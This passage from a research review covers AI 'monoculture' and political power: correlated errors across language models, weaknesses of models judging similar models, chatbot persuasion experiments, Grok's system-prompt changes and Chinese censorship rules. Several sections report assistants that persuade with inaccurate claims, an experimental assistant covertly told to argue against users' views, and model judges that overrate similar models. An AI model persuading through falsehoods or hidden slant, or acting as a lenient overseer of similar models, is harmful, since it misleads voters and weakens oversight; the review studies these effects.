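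Gorecki and Hardt's *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025) gives less reason to worry about exclusion. It tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks and found that the models were similar, but that it was rare for all of them to fail the same person. Rewording the prompt made a single model's decisions vary somewhat. The findings may differ from Kim's because the employers in Kim's study rejected three quarters of applicants, which meant many rejections could coincide.

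### Hard questions or similar models?

Models can share mistakes just because some questions are hard. Suppose two models never fail the easy half of a test, and each fails 40% of the hard half independently of the other. Each model then fails 20% of the whole test, and both fail on 8% of the questions. An analyst who ignored difficulty would expect both to fail on only 4%.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the kind of test results that Kim and colleagues had used, applying a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. Most of the apparent similarity shrank, and some pairs of AI models seemed slightly less alike than expected by chance. Garg had also worked on Kim and colleagues' study.

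But this correction can also hide real similarity, because it infers a question's difficulty from how many models fail it. If every model fails a question because they all learned from the same misleading page, the analysis treats the question as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the similarity between them seemed to vanish, but it reappeared as they added other companies' models. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any amount of agreement.

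A better test measures difficulty without using the models under comparison. Kohli, whose nine models were worth about two independent votes, measured difficulty by how much 100 people disagreed about each item. Difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would have achieved, or about 14% with a finer scale. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* measured difficulty by how weaker models performed, and on its main test, adjusting for it barely changed the correlation between leading models. So some of the similarity seems real, although a question that is easy for people may still be hard for every language model.

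Some wrong answers are also more plausible than others, so random choice is too low a baseline. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead compares each pair's matching wrong answers with how often other models' wrong answers match on the same question. This correction helps identify pairs that are unusually alike, but it leaves out any misconception that all the models share.

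The cause of a shared mistake makes little difference to a citizen. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but a majority vote would often have rejected that answer.

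### Does a second company help?

A public agency has a good reason to buy from two suppliers if models from different companies make mistakes more independently than models from the same company. Four recent studies measured this for pairs of models from the same company and pairs from different companies. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested models on mathematics, science and general knowledge. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on judging whether claims were true. Kohli tested models on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested models on choosing the better of two answers.

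| Study | Error correlation, same company or model family | Error correlation, different ones |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Chen | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.26 |

*Chen's figures are for a mix of tests, and those of Gorbett and colleagues for one method of reading a model's verdict from its internal activity.*

Buying from a second company reduces shared error only modestly at best. In Kohli's data, each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies, and the most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also tested three newer models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

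Making AI models more accurate can reduce their shared errors more than making them less alike. Suppose two assistants each accept 20% of false claims about an election, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both will accept 9.8% of the false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while lowering each assistant's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. Gorbett and colleagues found something similar in practice, where choosing models from different families did not consistently reduce shared errors. With one method, it reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%, but with another, it raised the share from 8.4% to 8.9%.

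Correlations between pairs also understate how often every model fails at once. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, compared with about 2% predicted from the correlations between pairs. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Citizens who consulted all 67 models on such questions would still get a wrong answer.

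People don't make fully independent errors either. Kohli estimates that ten people are worth between four and six independent votes on the same tasks, although this estimate comes from pooled answers rather than from tracking individuals. Replacing ten human reviewers with nine AI models could still remove more than half of an institution's independent judgment.

### Models that judge other models

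Companies increasingly use one model to check another's work, and an auditor might do the same to look for political bias. Such checks are too generous when the models make similar errors. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models, this judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The overstatement was largest for models from the judge's own company. The judge also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

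Goel and colleagues studied the same problem in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). According to Kim and colleagues, Goel's measure adjusts for accuracy and uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it can detect similarity even when the final answers differ. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that models used as judges give higher scores to models like themselves. An agency that buys one of the best models to supervise the one it already uses may therefore get less supervision than it expects.

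### Open-ended answers

Most questions people ask an assistant don't come with a list of options. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a slogan or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They scored how close two answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. Answers to the same request from different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When asked to describe a phone case, some models from different companies used the same phrases.

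Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to unrelated requests are a poor comparison, because two answers to the same request share a topic, a vocabulary and a format. Even when such answers express different ideas, they typically score about 0.7 for similarity. With this fairer baseline, much of the similarity disappears, but very similar pairs were still two to three times as common in the original data as among answers with different ideas.

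Neither study collected human answers for comparison. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that on creative tasks models' answers resemble one another much more than people's do. Schaeffer and colleagues also accept that answers to some prompts are highly concentrated. When they asked 15 models from three companies for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. A shared metaphor does no political harm, but someone who asks several assistants for arguments about a housing plan may get the same few from each.

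### Forecasts

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to give probabilities for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters.

The 0.77 figure exaggerates how alike the models are. Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Two forecasters who said 50% every time would have a correlation of 1, because the outcome alone would determine both errors. The human figures may come from different kinds of estimate. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence that they are alike.

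Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had absorbed the models' errors. He compared human forecasts from before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 with those from several months after, using 179 questions that were open at the launch. The forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they also moved towards what eventually happened. After allowing for this, Spiro detected no influence from the models.

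This is weak evidence that errors don't spread. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models and so had little reason to defer to them. People who know less about a subject may copy an assistant more readily.

### Why competing models are alike

Developers keep most details of their training secret, so researchers can rarely trace a shared mistake to its source. The earlier experiments with shared training records suggest that shared public text is a likely cause. Spiro suggests that models may also inherit biases from the people who wrote that text. On questions from before ChatGPT's launch, human forecasters and models were most biased on roughly the same subjects. But this comparison covered only five subject areas, and the pattern disappeared in later questions.

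Similar training methods could also make models alike. Developers reward answers that people prefer, which may lead all their models towards the same kind of helpful answer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested a related explanation by giving three small models extra training that rewarded preferred answers. The correlation between their errors fell from 0.17 to 0.15, so this kind of training doesn't seem to explain the similarity by itself.

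Distillation is another possible cause. A developer distils a model by training another one on its answers, and the second model can learn the first one's mistakes along with its knowledge. If a company distils a rival's model, users who switch between the two may find the same errors in both. Distillation can also happen by accident, when the text that developers collect from the web includes pages written by AI.

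Jiang and colleagues suggest that such contamination or shared data pipelines could explain the resemblance between companies' models, such as the 0.81 similarity between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, but they could not test either idea. In one extreme case, Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public link between the two models. Similar web text seems unlikely to produce a match that close.

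If distillation is common, a society has fewer independent sources of judgment than it has AI companies. A bias that one owner put into its model could pass to a competitor's model, and users who switched to avoid the bias would still encounter it.

### Making models differ

A developer can try to build variety into training. Cohen and colleagues ask whether someone with a single dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person. The answer depends on why a model fails. Some errors come from random choices in training, such as the order in which the model sees its examples. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for certain stable training methods, repeating the training with new random choices makes joint failure much rarer for people a single model would usually get right.

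Repetition cannot fix errors that come from gaps in the data. For an illness that affects one claimant in 1,000, a developer would need about 4,600 past cases to be 99% sure of including at least one with that illness. These results come from learning theory and don't establish how well the method would work on large language models.

Users can also mix stronger and weaker models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, leading models and weaker open-weight ones had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five weak models to a panel of six leading ones made it equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But weak models make different mistakes partly because they make many more of them, and the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of just three leading models.

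Checking two models for contradictions can reveal some of the errors they share, even if nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues give two models a claim and its opposite, such as "the deadline is before October 1" and "the deadline is October 1 or later". If both models accept both claims, both must have accepted the same false one. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted. An election monitor could use it on assistants from rival companies, but it would miss cases where both consistently gave the same wrong date.

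### Values, and questions without an answer key

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) measured similarity in values, which are closer to politics than exam results are. The study, led by researchers at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants read everyday requests and chose among answers written to reflect different values. For example, someone coping with a loss might prefer religious comfort or secular advice. Other answers differed in whether they prioritized individual freedom or economic and physical security.

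People within each country disagreed widely, but almost all of the 21 models leaned towards secular values and individual freedom when they answered the same requests in English. Only 41% of people had preferences within the range that the models covered. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved towards traditional values and security in Hindi. Zhang and colleagues classified the models' answers with GPT-4o, which agreed with their own labels for 80 to 91% of the answers they had prepared.

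The models could express other values but seldom did by default. Sets of four answers from one model included a traditional one 15% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues asked the model for four answers representing diverse values, the share rose to 60%. They used this technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of more than 233,000 human choices between answers, which developers can use to train models for people with different values. In their tests, models learned these preferences better from varied answers from one model than from ordinary answers from 21 models. A dominant AI system could therefore offer its users more variety than competing systems do now, but only if its owner chose to.

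These results concern broad values, and exam scores are even weaker evidence about political judgments, because political questions often have no answer key. If five assistants all recommend a higher minimum wage, researchers can count the agreement but can't call it a shared error. Kohli treats the majority view of 100 people as correct. That works for judging what a sentence means, but in politics it would count every minority opinion as a mistake. Researchers can instead compare the variety in models' answers with the variety in people's answers, as Zhang and colleagues do. Jo and colleagues point out that someone then has to choose which people to include in the comparison.

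Voters also sometimes want assistants to agree. Five assistants that all refuse to recommend a candidate will look identical, and many people would prefer them to refuse. Measurements of shared error are most useful for political questions that have an answer, such as who can vote, what a law requires or whether a minister is under investigation. They are of little use for detecting deliberate slant, because two assistants that make the same mistakes in chemistry could describe the same strike very differently if their owners had told them to.

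## Experiments and surveys: persuasion and social trust

An owner who slants an AI system's answers gains political power only if the answers change what people think. Since 2025, researchers have measured this in experiments with tens of thousands of people, most of them paid to discuss politics with a chatbot. These conversations change opinions a good deal, but using a chatbot for everyday tasks seems to change them much less.

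### What one conversation can do

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on British adults in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that tried to change their minds, and then rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues. The study reports 76,977 participants, but Simon (2026) puts the number of people at more than 42,000 in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, so some probably took part more than once.

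Models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. When the researchers told a model to rely on facts and evidence, it moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to each person's views and background added less than one point. Extra training helped more, raising the effect of one small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9 and making it as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o. A developer therefore doesn't need to be rich or dominate the market to build a persuasive chatbot.

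The most persuasive models were less accurate. Across all models, 81% of claims were accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, because a model told to invent information was no more persuasive.

In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues tested persuasion about real candidates. They randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. The participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). Similar experiments involved 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections (Waldron, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, 2026). For comparison,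 political advertising realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025).

Lin and colleagues told every chatbot to stick to facts, but the chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. An owner who wanted a neutral assistant might therefore still give some voters worse information than others.

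AI now persuades better than skilled people do, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader, including professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters. The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than the canvassers. It also persuaded people to give about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than a control group gave, compared with about 7 pence more for the canvassers.

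AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When AI was limited to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. How much they thought a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate.

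| Experiment | Who talked to the AI | Immediate shift, out of 100 | What remained later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | British adults, on policy | 9.4 points on average | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect after one month |
| Lin and colleagues, United States | Trump voters, with a pro-Harris chatbot | 3.9 points | About a third after one month |
| Lin and colleagues, United States | Harris voters, with a pro-Trump chatbot | 1.5 points | About a third after one month |
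| Lin and colleagues, Canada and Poland | Voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate | About 10 points | – |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Online participants, on UK policy | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

Most of the effect fades, so an owner who wanted lasting influence would have to repeat the message. A dominant assistant could do that more easily than a campaign, because its users come back every day.

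### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this possibility on 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. They built an assistant much like ChatGPT and paid people to use it for four weeks to get them used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The others kept the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

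Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, hidden persuasion would have changed about 1 vote in 100 and the open conversation about 21 in 100. The estimate of 1 in 100 is imprecise enough that the true effect could be zero.

One reason for the small effect is that people rarely gave the assistant a chance to bring up basic income, which it mentioned in only about 3.4% of conversations. Even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to the home screen, 40% of the users never saw a persuasive message. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because users whose earlier conversations had offered the most chances got more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, and were no more persuaded. A passing remark in a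 conversation about something else is probably much less persuasive than a full discussion.

About half of American adults use a chatbot of some kind, according to a Pew survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). If half of all voters used one dominant assistant, and hidden persuasion changed the votes of 1% of those users, 0.5% of all voters would switch sides and the margin would change by one percentage point, which could decide a close election. This is probably an overestimate because the experimental assistant always argued against the user's own view, whereas many users would already agree with an owner who favoured one side.

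Users of the slanted version rated it as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they trusted it as much as other users did and used it just as often during the experiment. Sinclair's television viewers, by contrast, hardly reacted to a change in their news. The users' reaction is therefore mildly encouraging evidence that competition could discipline an AI company. Users of a dominant system might be just as annoyed but have no comparable assistant to switch to.

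Velez and colleagues changed the assistant's instructions but not its training, and kept its arguments brief to avoid suspicion. A determined owner could do more, though users would presumably be harder to persuade on a better-known issue. The experiment also tested only whether an assistant could persuade people with arguments. It provides little evidence about the effect of omitting news, such as a corruption inquiry, which is how the bribed newspapers in the economic models do harm.

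### Attention and elections

Only a small share of chatbot conversations are about elections. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that, in the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Nearly 6% concerned politics and social issues more broadly. Because chatbots have many millions of users, even small percentages can mean a lot of conversations. McQue reports that chatbots have recommended candidates and got voting facts wrong.

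Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion would cost a campaign $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is modest because the campaign still has to pay to reach people. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a campaign in the 2026 midterms that reported replies from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted with chatbot text messages.

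Tadepalli also notes that Republicans did about 90% of the spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, since an advertisement isn't a conversation and polls can be wrong for many reasons. The low reply rate is better evidence about campaigns, but the owner of a popular assistant doesn't have that problem, because users start the conversations themselves.

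### One persuader or rivals on both sides

Each conversation in these political experiments had only one persuader. Vargiu and Nai caution that real voters hear many conflicting messages and can ignore the ones they dislike. If every side has an equally persuasive chatbot, the effects might largely cancel out.

The American results suggest that the effects of rival chatbots wouldn't cancel out completely. Suppose Trump and Harris voters are equally numerous, and everyone talks to the chatbot that supports the other candidate. Trump voters move 3.9 points towards Harris and Harris voters move 1.5 points towards Trump, so the average voter moves 1.2 points towards Harris. With only a pro-Harris chatbot, the average voter would move about 2 points. This calculation leaves out any effect on a candidate's existing supporters, but it shows that competition only partly offsets a chatbot's influence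 when one side's chatbot is more effective.

Rival AI systems may well differ in how persuasive they are. Chen, Kalla and Le, in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), asked models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to persuade Americans about the minimum wage and immigration. According to Velez and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude models tended to be the most persuasive.

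Opposing arguments can also help people find the truth. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technical subjects. Some participants then read a debate in which two AI systems each defended one of the statements, and the share who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Others questioned a single AI adviser that defended one statement, and their accuracy did not improve. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) made a similar comparison using claims about COVID-19 and also found debate more helpful.

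By design, the single adviser defended the false statement half the time. An honest adviser would presumably have helped, perhaps more than a debate. Debate is most useful to people who can't tell whether their adviser is honest, such as anyone who relies on an AI system whose owner has political interests. Based on the percentages, only about 90 people seem to have judged the debates, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

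Both debaters were copies of the same model, Claude Opus 4.5. A dominant system could therefore give users some of the benefits of competition by arguing both sides itself. But its owner would decide which questions to debate and which two positions to include.

Campaigns could face the same problem. Hackenburg and colleagues warn in their 2026 study that if rival parties all use the most persuasive AI systems, the companies that build those systems could give one side an advantage by choosing which positions their models can be used to argue for. Equal access would not prevent this. Several competing suppliers would help, provided that each side could find at least one willing to let its models argue that side's case.

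Carro and colleagues also had language models judge the debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's appeared to fall from 85.3% to 78.9%. A person who asks an AI agent to weigh rival arguments may lose the benefit of hearing them.

### Trust in AI, institutions and other people

Surveys mostly measure trust in AI, which varies widely between countries. A 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG covered about 48,000 people in 47 countries, and 46% said they were willing to trust AI systems. The share was 57% in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones.

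The Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries that year whether they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI well. The median shares who did were 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. A dominant American system would be regulated by a government that only a minority of people in many countries trust to do it well.

In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. A Republican was president at the time, so the gap may reflect opinions of the government more than opinions of AI, and it could reverse after an election.

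People can distrust AI in general and still trust the assistant they use. During the first four weeks of Velez and colleagues' experiment, participants' average trust in their assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, and ended higher than their trust in AI generally. A company could therefore become dominant in a country where most people say they don't trust AI.

None of these questions measures social trust. AI may affect that trust only indirectly, by changing what people learn about one another and whether they think others have been misled.

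### Shared facts and shared scandals

No study has varied the number of AI systems across a society and measured social trust, so two opposing hypotheses remain open. One is that a single shared system might be better for trust, because people who start from the same facts have less reason to think their opponents are lying, while several systems would let each political camp choose the one that agrees with it. The other is that several systems might be better, because people can check one against another and a scandal at one company doesn't discredit everyone's source of facts.

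Some evidence suggests that AI can bring people's views closer together. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) found that conversations with a chatbot reduced disagreement among Americans about the war in Ukraine and immigration policy. In the first of its two experiments, polarisation fell by 20 percentage points, and the effect lasted for a month. In another experiment, with more than 5,000 voters around the 2024 American election, AI-generated warnings about false election rumours reduced confidence in the rumours and, before election day, also raised trust in the election.

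These results support only part of the case for a shared system. The researchers designed their chatbots to reduce disagreement or correct rumours, and a dominant company might have no such aim. Several competing assistants could also reduce disagreement if they all gave accurate answers. And people who agree more about a war, or trust an election more, don't necessarily trust their neighbours more.

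A reputation for bias can make even good information less convincing. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison had GPT-4.1 try to persuade Americans of views that academic economists broadly share, and found that it was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), Orchinik and Rand found that a short warning before a conversation also helped people resist an AI's arguments.

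This scepticism protects people from a manipulative assistant, but it also leads them to reject accurate answers. If a scandal gave a dominant system a reputation for bias, everyone in a society could stop believing their main source of facts at the same time, even when it was right. With many competing systems, people could switch to a rival, as Grok's users could in May 2025 when it started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

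Losing trust in AI could make people trust each other less if they concluded that their fellow citizens' opinions came from a manipulated AI system and were not worth taking seriously. This seems plausible when nearly everyone uses the same system, but none of these experiments tested it.

### Does checking several assistants help?

Someone who asks three assistants and gets the same answer will probably feel more confident in it, even though competing models share many errors. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), participants discussed social issues with either one AI agent or several. Those who talked to several felt more pressure to agree and moved further towards the agents' view, although the conversations had the same content.

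*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) distinguishes two reasons people go along with a group. They may assume the others are more likely to be right, or they may want to avoid the social consequences of disagreeing. Disagreeing with a chatbot has no obvious social consequences, but a user may well treat several chatbots as several experts.

Adding an assistant that disagrees may be more valuable than adding one that agrees. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), people who watched one AI agent try to persuade another found the persuader more convincing when the second agent gave in than when it held out, though neither result differed significantly from the control condition. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) studied groups in which people and AI agents had to settle on a shared description. The agents had the most influence when they agreed with one another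 from the start and kept to the same wording. People resisted expressions they thought came from an AI, but adopted those close to what the rest of the group was saying.

Many competing AI systems could make a shared mistake more believable than a single system would. If five assistants gave the same wrong voter registration deadline, a voter who checked all five would be more certain of it than one who had asked only one assistant.

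### Do partisans choose different assistants?

People can compare assistants only if they use more than one, and they may prefer the one that shares their politics. There is little direct evidence on whether they do, because counts of users and sessions don't record how people vote. The best evidence comes from the social network X, where users can publicly ask an AI assistant whether a post is true.

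In 2025, Renault, Mosleh and Rand analysed about 1.7 million requests on X for two assistants, Grok and Perplexity, to check posts. The people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. When both assistants checked the same post, their ratings agreed only a little more than half the time. The pattern resembles the one in American cable news, but users of X are not typical voters, and some may have picked Grok simply because it belongs to the network's owner.

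Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people read fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. An accurate correction may therefore fail to convince the people who most need it if it comes from an assistant with a political reputation.

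## Observed cases: political pressure on deployed AI systems

Grok's political reputation comes partly from changes its owner made in 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, runs Grok on X, the social network Musk owns. A developer can steer a finished model within minutes by editing its system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. xAI did this repeatedly, so Grok is probably the best-documented case of an owner changing an AI system's political answers.

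### Grok's changing instructions

In February 2025, X users discovered an instruction that stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI removed the instruction. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had acted without approval.

In May, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa for several hours. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change, and began publishing Grok's system prompts. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* points out that many of Grok's answers had contradicted Musk's opinions on immigration and transgender issues, so the model did not automatically reflect its owner's views.

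xAI changed the prompt again in early July. One user then got an answer that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", with a citation of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Fortune (2025) quoted an outside expert, Lucas Hansen, who traced the shift to the new prompt.

To measure how Grok's political answers had changed, New York Times reporters ran it with the prompts xAI had used at different times and asked it 41 questions written by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025) quotes their finding that by July 11, answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy, while answers to about a third, mostly on social issues such as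 abortion, had moved to the left.

Changing a system prompt therefore takes little effort but gives imprecise control over a model's answers. Some of Musk's interventions led to extreme or offensive answers, which xAI later withdrew, according to The Decoder. Digital Watch's *Musk's influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* reports that later changes brought Grok closer to neutral again.

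An owner may also influence a model without trying to. xAI explained in July that when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, the model searched for what Musk or the company had said on the subject and tried to match it. To fix this, the company added a line to the prompt requiring independent analysis (Willison, 2025). If a dominant assistant behaved like this, one person's public remarks could shape the answer everyone got.

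Competition limited the effect mainly because few people depended on Grok, and anyone who got a strange answer could ask another assistant the same question. The most blatant changes also drew so much ridicule that xAI quickly reversed them. The shift in ordinary political answers was harder to see. The Times published its test about two months after the July change, and reporters could do the test only because they had the old prompts and could run the model with them. If an owner builds in a slant during training, there is no such text to examine.

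### One set of rules for every Chinese model

China has many competing AI companies, and all of them answer to the same regulator. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the rules, which took effect on August 15, 2023. Models must uphold "core socialist values", and companies must keep them from producing content that incites separatism or harms the nation's image. A company whose service could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before release. The regulator recorded 238 such registrations in 2024.

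The regulator also checks how models answer politically sensitive questions. During a campaign from April to July 2025, it reported that the company BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their filters.

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. Many were about protests, dissidents and other subjects the government is known to censor.

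| Model | Developer's country | Refusals when asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60% |
| DeepSeek | China | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 10% |
| Five GPT and Llama models | United States | 0% to 2.8% |

Some of the answers users did get were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10% for the American models.

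Chinese developers train on Chinese text, which decades of censorship have already shaped, so their models might refuse political questions even without any pressure on the companies. Pan and Xu offer three reasons to doubt that this is the whole explanation. Even in English, the Chinese models refused more often than the American ones, and the gap between the two groups was larger than the gap between languages. The groups differed much less on 30 questions that the government treats as less sensitive. ChatGLM had the fewest refusals of the Chinese models and was the only one released before the rules took effect. Pan and Xu caution that none of this proves the rules caused the refusals, and ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain why it refused less.

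The differences between Chinese models probably give users only limited choice. If the three models released under the rules refused questions independently, all three would refuse the same question only about 7% of the time. The true figure is presumably much higher, because the regulator tells all three companies to block the same subjects. Users in China also can't easily turn to a foreign assistant, since the government began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023.

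People outside China can compare Chinese models with others. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* finds that models' ratings of political figures vary with both the developer's region and the language of the question. Five models developed under five governments would therefore give a reader a wider range of political views than five developed under one. But many developers outside China build products on Chinese open-weight models, and their users may not know who made the model they are using.

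### Washington as a customer

A government that can't legally dictate a model's answers can still decide which models it buys. In July 2025, President Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology developers should not build into them. A company that breaks these terms can lose its contract and have to pay for removing its model.

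The order cited a real case in which an image generator changed the race or sex of historical figures. Google had already stopped Gemini from generating images of people in 2024, without a federal order, after users publicised the errors.

Formally, the order covers only what agencies buy. A developer could build a separate version for the government, but changing the model that everyone uses may be cheaper. The government also decides what counts as neutral, and a developer that disagrees with an official's judgment knows that the agency can buy from a rival. It is hard to tell how much the order has changed models' answers, because a company that wants a contract can quietly adjust its model in advance.

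The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, was far more public. It concerned what the military could do with a model rather than what the model told citizens. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a chronology based on a court's opinion. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work, but its contracts still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept the term, and the company refused on February 26.

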